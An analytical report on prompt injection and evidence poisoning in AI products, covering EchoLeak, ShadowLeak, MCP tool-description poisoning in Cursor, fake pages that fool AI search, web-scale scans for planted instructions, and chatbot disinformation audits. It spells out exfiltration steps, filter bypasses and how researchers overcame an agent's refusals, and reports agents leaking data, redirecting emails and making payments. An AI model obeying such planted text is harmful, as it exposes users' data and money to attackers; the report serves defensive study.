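Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it answers a question. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, built an attack on this weakness and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the steps:

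1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch these, but the email was worded as if for its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves part of the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each headed as a guide to a different subject, such as staff leave, and each repeating the instructions. If the software cuts the email into chunks, each chunk is another chance to match a question.
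3. Following the instructions, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information in its context and adds it to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot's software removes links to outside sites from answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link. The researchers used another.
5. Copilot presents the address as an image, which the browser tries to load without waiting for a click.
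6. The browser accepts images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address passed to it, so it delivered the data to the attacker.

The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

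The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any documents it had retrieved, so the damage would have depended partly on what the employee was asking about. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. That closes the route EchoLeak used, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in an email.

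Nobody is known to have lost data to EchoLeak, and similar attacks had come before, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a working AI product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's article, calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in how little it required of the victim and how many safeguards it got past. Two of those safeguards, the link filter and the list of approved sites, were ordinary software, which can stop a leak only if its developers have thought of every way data could get out.

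### ShadowLeak: a research agent with access to email

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. With both Gmail and web access, it met all three conditions for data theft. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers exploited this combination in 2025.

The attacker sends the user an email about a company reorganisation. It contains instructions that can be hidden in tiny or white text. Later, the user asks Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent reads a genuine email containing the employee's name and home address. It also reads the attacker's email, which presents the attacker's server as an official service for looking up staff. The agent then opens a URL on that server that includes the employee's details.

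This attack sent the data directly from OpenAI's servers, not through the employee's browser as in EchoLeak, so the victim's employer couldn't have seen or blocked the request with its own security software. Radware also found no limit on which web addresses the agent could open. Anthropic's rule against Claude composing web addresses would have blocked this version of the attack, although Ayush Paul later found a way around it.

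Radware also describes the attempts that failed. The agent refused a plain request to send the data, and it refused again when the researchers wrote in the email that the user had asked for this. It treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. Naming the right tool and telling the agent to keep trying sometimes worked, but in some runs the agent left out the personal details. Finally, the researchers told it to encode the details first, on the pretext of protecting them, and this worked every time.

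The researchers don't say how many times they repeated that test or how many different user requests they tried, so their 100% success rate applies to one polished email in a situation they had prepared. The earlier failures are just as informative, because they show that the model resisted simple attacks but not a patient attacker who could see its responses, as in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues.

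The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved in September. Radware doesn't describe the fix, so its readers can't tell whether OpenAI blocked only this attack or the whole class of similar attacks. The researchers believe the same method would work through calendars, shared files and other connected services, but demonstrated it only with Gmail. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes harm the flaw could have caused, not harm to an actual victim.

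### Instructions in a tool's description

An attacker can also reach an agent through its tools. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A supplier's server provides the tools and a description of what each one does, and the software puts these descriptions in the model's context. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two experiments with Cursor, a coding agent, in which researchers planted instructions in the tool descriptions.

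The first experiment used a tool that added two numbers. Its description also told the model to read two files, a settings file that typically contains login details and a private key for logging in to other computers, and to pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers. Cursor did so after asking the user to approve the tool call, but the request didn't show everything the call would send, and the key stayed hidden even in the expanded view. Even an attentive user couldn't have seen what they were approving, so approval fatigue wasn't the problem here.

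In the second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The adding tool's description included a false requirement to send all emails to an address that belonged to the attacker. Cursor then sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack didn't require Cursor to use the adding tool, because the tool's description was already in the context.

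Invariant Labs points out that a supplier can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. It recommends showing users the full descriptions, checking that they haven't changed, and controlling the flow of data between servers. The report describes no victims or vendor fixes. Invariant Labs says that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier were also susceptible, but both experiments were on Cursor.

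This attack is harder to start than EchoLeak because the user has to connect the attacker's tool. A malicious program installed on the user's own computer might also be able to read their files without a model's help. The second experiment is therefore more worrying, because it gave one supplier influence over another supplier's tool. It also matters for designs such as CaMeL, whose guarantee depends on tool descriptions being trustworthy. If an attacker wrote one of the descriptions, the planner could make a harmful plan before reading any outside document.

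### Why the number of reports says little about risk

Companies that sell protection for AI systems produced all three reports. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed the flaws in their products. But the security companies have a reason to look for dramatic attacks and little reason to publish failed ones. The number of case reports therefore depends on how much researchers look and publish, as well as on how vulnerable the products are.

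The reports also become outdated quickly. Microsoft and OpenAI had fixed their products before the flaws became public, and the models in them have since been replaced. But a new product can still have the same design mistakes, such as a list of approved sites that includes one that fetches any address it is given.

It is also hard to know whether anyone was harmed. EchoLeak kept the email out of Copilot's answer, and ShadowLeak showed the user nothing, so a victim of either might never have found out. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than Ravia's remark that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, because Microsoft could search its own records, but neither proves that there were no victims.

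### A false page about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested a simpler attack in 2026. In an article on a personal website, Germain ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. Germain says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked.

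This is evidence poisoning, since the page, as Germain describes it, contained false statements but no instructions to the model. The attack was also much simpler than EchoLeak. Once the search tools could find the article, a user asked about a subject that hardly anyone else had written about, and the system repeated what it found. Guerra and colleagues exploited the same lack of competing pages in their experiment with invented claims.

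Germain also published a page about traffic police who were skilled with hula hoops. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the subject during the conversation, and Google's summary named some of the invented officers. Her search is useful confirmation because she was not the attacker, and it shows that the problem remained after the BBC had published Germain's findings. Google and OpenAI had told Germain that they knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it.

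Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article claiming victory in a later contest in Paris, but the AI system still named Germain as the champion. Germain attributes this to other pages that had mentioned the first ranking by then, including the BBC article that exposed it as false. If he is right, debunking a false claim could make AI systems more likely to repeat it, because a search system would have more pages that mention it. One failed attempt can't establish this, but it does show that publishing a page doesn't always change the AI system's answer, even on a silly subject.

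Believing the ranking probably harmed nobody. However, Germain also found companies using similar methods for profit. In one case, an AI answer about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. In others, answers to financial questions relied on promotional material. Germain doesn't identify anyone who was harmed, but these examples come from businesses seeking customers rather than researchers testing a product. The reports on EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and Cursor contain no such examples.

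False pages are also harder to defend against than the flaws in Copilot. Microsoft could block a particular kind of link, but a search tool has to retrieve pages and report their contents. A better system might have answered that the only source for the ranking was the winner's own website. To do that, it would have to assess who wrote a page and what they stood to gain, as a human fact-checker would.

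### A forged click in the browser

The security company Manifold Security found that any other browser extension the user had installed could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups this disclosure with three others from July 2026 and says all four share one flaw, but at least this one differs importantly from prompt injection because it involves no planted text.

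The assistant has nine built-in tasks that the user starts with a click. It didn't check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it would then read the data without alerting the user.

In this attack, the model follows the product's own built-in tasks rather than text written by the attacker, so training it to resist planted instructions would make no difference. Claude's good results against injection in browser tests don't cover this attack either. The software could fix the problem directly by checking that the click is genuine.

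### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The theft does not prove that prompt injection has cost someone billions, though readers could easily mistake it for proof because an AI tool played a part and it is the only case here with a large known loss.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said that the attacker might have used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit the withdrawals. Binance gave a fuller account on 3 November, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises:

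- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.
- In September, the attackers offered a second engineer an interview at a company that didn't exist. The coding test they set contained malicious software.
- On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
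- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames the theft on "vibe coding" (having an AI write software), but the article's own details don't support this. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, but clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing other software. The advertisement worked by deceiving the engineer and didn't need a model to read it.

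Binance's account, as reported, doesn't show that planted text played any part in the theft. Planted text could have played a part only on 20 October, when the attackers used the internal tool. For this to be indirect prompt injection, the tool would have had to read the attackers' text while working for someone else. Constantin mentions no such text in the summary and doesn't explain what the tool did. Since the attackers already controlled an employee's computer, they may simply have given the tool orders as if they were that employee. This seems more likely, but it is an inference.

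In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, similarly considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the only novelty. The other methods included a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad permission, and Segal says that "none of it required a model".

Binance promised to cover customers' losses, and by 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. In *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, Cabral (2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, which are the usual repairs after a break-in. If the attackers did give the tool orders through an employee's account, a filter for planted instructions would have found none, and even CaMeL would have treated the orders as the user's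 own. It might have helped to limit more tightly what the tool could do for any one employee, or to require approval by a second person on another computer.

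## Measurements of planted instructions and falsehoods on the public web

Case reports can't show how common planted text is, so researchers have also searched copies of the public web for planted instructions. Falsehoods are harder to search for, so auditors have instead asked chatbots about known false stories and counted how often the answers repeated them.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, because running a language model on that many pages would have cost too much. They took these phrases from research papers and industry reports,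 then generated variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns.

Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases that injections use, so a matching phrase doesn't prove that a page contains an injection. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches, inspected examples and kept only text that works as an instruction to an AI system. The exception was HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The reviewers counted every match in a header as genuine because such phrases have no normal use there.

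Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages (about 8 per million) across 285 hosts. An agent that read 30 randomly chosen pages per task would encounter one of these pages in about 1 in 4,000 tasks. Real agents read search results rather than random pages, so their exposure could be higher or lower. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but attackers can try to raise a page's search ranking.

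Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that others supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. An operator can add one instruction to every page of a site, so the number of pages with injections overstates how many people plant them. For example, 1,463 pages with a request for a story were on two hosts.

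### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, and confirmed another 3,312 injections. They searched these two only for suspicious phrases, so the results can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows in this table add up to more than the total.

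| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it reusing personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections look like protests against AI companies that collect web pages. The most common one is an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as offensive, but a site owner who wants to keep a page out of a training set might see it as self-defence. Attempts to steal data, the main concern in research on agents, made up less than 0.1% of the total.

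Some of the promotional injections could directly affect a fact-checker. One site had 540 pages with an instruction telling models to treat the page as the authority on its subject and distrust all other sources. A fact-checker that obeyed would stop comparing sources, even if every fact on the page were true.

Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one of them appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the hosts in the combined set. This repetition could come from shared software or from people copying a well-known phrase. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

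### Where they are and how long they last

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Just over half were in HTTP headers. Others were in programmers' comments or in structured data, which describes a page to search engines.

Another 4,608 injections were in ordinary parts of the page. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, they found 2,703 of them hidden and 236 visible. The usual ways of hiding the text were to match its colour to the background, cover it, place it outside the visible area or shrink it. A further 1,583 had disappeared, in some cases because a job advertisement had expired, and the remaining 86 were on pages that wouldn't load.

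To measure how long injections stay online, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy from the relevant date, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. But looking back from a single date over-represents long-lasting injections, because one that appeared in March and vanished in May would not be in the October crawl.

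### Whether models obey them

The researchers then tested 100 injections on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page containing each injection, in each of four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| Format given to the model | Runs in which it obeyed | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
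| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Many of the HTML and raw runs failed because the page was too long for the model's context. These failures don't show that the model resisted the injection, and they leave the user without a summary. However, they explain only a small part of the difference between formats. Excluding them raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text. The snapshots had few failures and a similarly low rate.

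Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the other formats retain clues that plain text loses. In HTML, a hidden sentence comes with the code that hides it, which is a clue that human readers weren't meant to see it. Converting the page to plain text removes that code, so the sentence looks like the rest of the article. However, a pipeline that extracts a page's text would never pass its model the half of the injections that are in headers, because headers appear only in the raw response.

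This matters to developers of fact-checkers, who have reason to use plain text because it is short, takes little compute to process and is easy to split into chunks. They can keep those advantages by opening the page in a browser first and discarding any text a reader couldn't see. That would not remove visible instructions or false statements, and it could remove useful material, such as text that appears only after a click.

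Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. A pipeline that uses a small model to summarise pages for a stronger one is therefore more vulnerable at that step. The proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in about a quarter of all runs, while small models did so in about 5%. In six runs, the model identified the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

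These rates are for injections found online, most of them not tuned to a particular model, so they don't contradict the much higher rates in adaptive tests. The models also had no tools, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would have paid someone or sent an email.

### Google's repeated scans

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes the company's search of Common Crawl. Software first looked for well-known phrases, then the Gemini model classified each match by intent, and finally people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection.

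The genuine injections included pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away, one of which tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes the malicious injections, which were instructions to send login details to an email address or delete all the files on the user's computer. Google judged that the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that one of the data-theft attempts was a site owner's experiment. It found few advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

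Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each edition of Common Crawl also covers a different set of pages, which could account for some of the change. The rise is a reason to repeat the scan, but two measurements three months apart can't establish a trend.

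### Reports of criminal use

The evidence of criminal use comes mainly from companies that sell protection against it. They have found real pages with malicious instructions, but little evidence that the instructions worked.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 13 cases in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). The most elaborate was a scam page selling "military glasses", which Unit 42 had first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement, hidden in different ways in case a filter caught some. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

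The team rates severity by how much harm an instruction would do if a model obeyed it, not by how likely that is. A hidden line telling AI systems to delete their database is therefore rated "critical", even on a site where it might be a prank. Of the injections in the team's own data, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. The team doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on.

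Visible text was the most common delivery method in that data, at 37.8%, but Khodayari and colleagues found few visible injections. The two teams collected their pages differently, and it isn't clear which set better represents what agents read. A developer who removed only hidden text could therefore miss anything from a few injections to more than a third.

The security company Forcepoint reported ten more live examples in April 2026, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One gave agents complete instructions for a PayPal payment, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, and another directed them to a donation page. Forcepoint thought that wording shared between sites suggested organised tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

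Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary online crime, a fake documentation site for a programming library. Its creator filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the library would find it. Hidden text and structured data presented a $3 licence key as the solution to an error and gave the agent payment instructions, and human visitors saw the same offer.

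Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox. Four made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test used Zscaler's own agent and no real money, though the company calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small amount the site requested. Those payments may have come from an earlier scam.

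The second site in the report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites to trust, a task much like fact-checking. None accepted the fake when they were also given the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

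Reports from different companies can describe the same attacker, so adding up their cases would count some of them twice. For example, a running-shoe site in Unit 42's list also appears in Zscaler's, where it is one of ten sites linked to a single GitHub account. Another of the ten is linked to code whose name suggests a fact-checking tool for language models, so the attacker may have had such tools in mind.

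Criminals have also begun selling tools for making injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July 2026, describes advertisements on closed forums for software that hides instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about $150 a month. The advertisements don't show that the software works, and in one sample PDF the instruction was in a place where an agent might never read it. Proofpoint, which sells email security, acknowledges that most reports on prompt injection still come from research rather than observed attacks. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to prompt injection because deceiving people still works well.

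### False stories aimed at chatbots

A search for suspicious phrases can't find false evidence, such as the wrong year on the altered Alderwick page. The audits described here therefore start from stories already known to be false and measure how chatbots handle them, rather than how many false pages exist.

The best-known audit concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of cases (Shumlianskyi, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, 2025). An earlier NewsGuard audit also found that chatbots repeated false stories in a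 third of their answers, but those stories came from a different network, which posed as local American news outlets (Sadeghi, 2024).

The peer-reviewed article *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the 33% figure. It objects that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

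In an April 2025 audit, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used the site to support the claim.

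The researchers attribute these results to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Almost all the citations came from questions about details that appeared in Pravda stories but not in mainstream news. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites should also have appeared in answers to general questions. They conclude that gaps in reliable information are a bigger problem than foreign manipulation.

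The audit is evidence against the idea that the network had changed chatbots' answers in general. But it is small, since most of the 416 answers came from repeating the same 13 questions, and all the models it tested are now obsolete. Huo's test of newer chatbots was similarly reassuring, except about AI search summaries.

The two explanations also overlap for a system that searches the web. The researchers accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues did with their invented claims and Germain did with the hot dog ranking. A lack of good sources explains why a chatbot finds the false page, but not who put it there.

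The researchers point out that ordinary users seldom ask such narrow questions. A fact-checker receives them more often, because people ask it about the particular names, places and figures in a rumour. Even among the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, a third presented it as one of several conflicting reports. A fact-checker that did this might return "conflicting evidence" for a story that somebody had made up. The researchers propose, as one remedy, that search engines detect data voids and warn the chatbots that use their results.

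### What the measurements miss

The scans are most likely to find crude injections, because those contain the well-known phrases. A search for commands to ignore earlier instructions would probably have missed the EchoLeak email and many of the attacks that succeeded in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. Google's finding that few attacks were advanced may therefore partly reflect how Google searched. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, since their scan could also miss injections in other languages, in disguised text and in images.

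A site can also show its instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents and send Common Crawl a harmless page. Common Crawl's archive omits most social media and everything behind a login, including shared documents and email. The EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks both arrived by email.

Other limits make the counts overstate the threat. A planted page has no effect unless a pipeline retrieves it and the model acts on it. Many of the pages in these scans belong to people who want AI systems to leave them alone, not to attackers. Such pages could still interfere with an honest fact-checker, for example by making its model return random numbers instead of summarizing a source it needs.

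Measuring successful attacks would require records of what agents read and what they did next. The companies that run the agents have these records, but outsiders scanning the web do not. Even with the records, a forbidden payment would be easier to find than a wrong verdict, because someone would first have to discover that the verdict was wrong.
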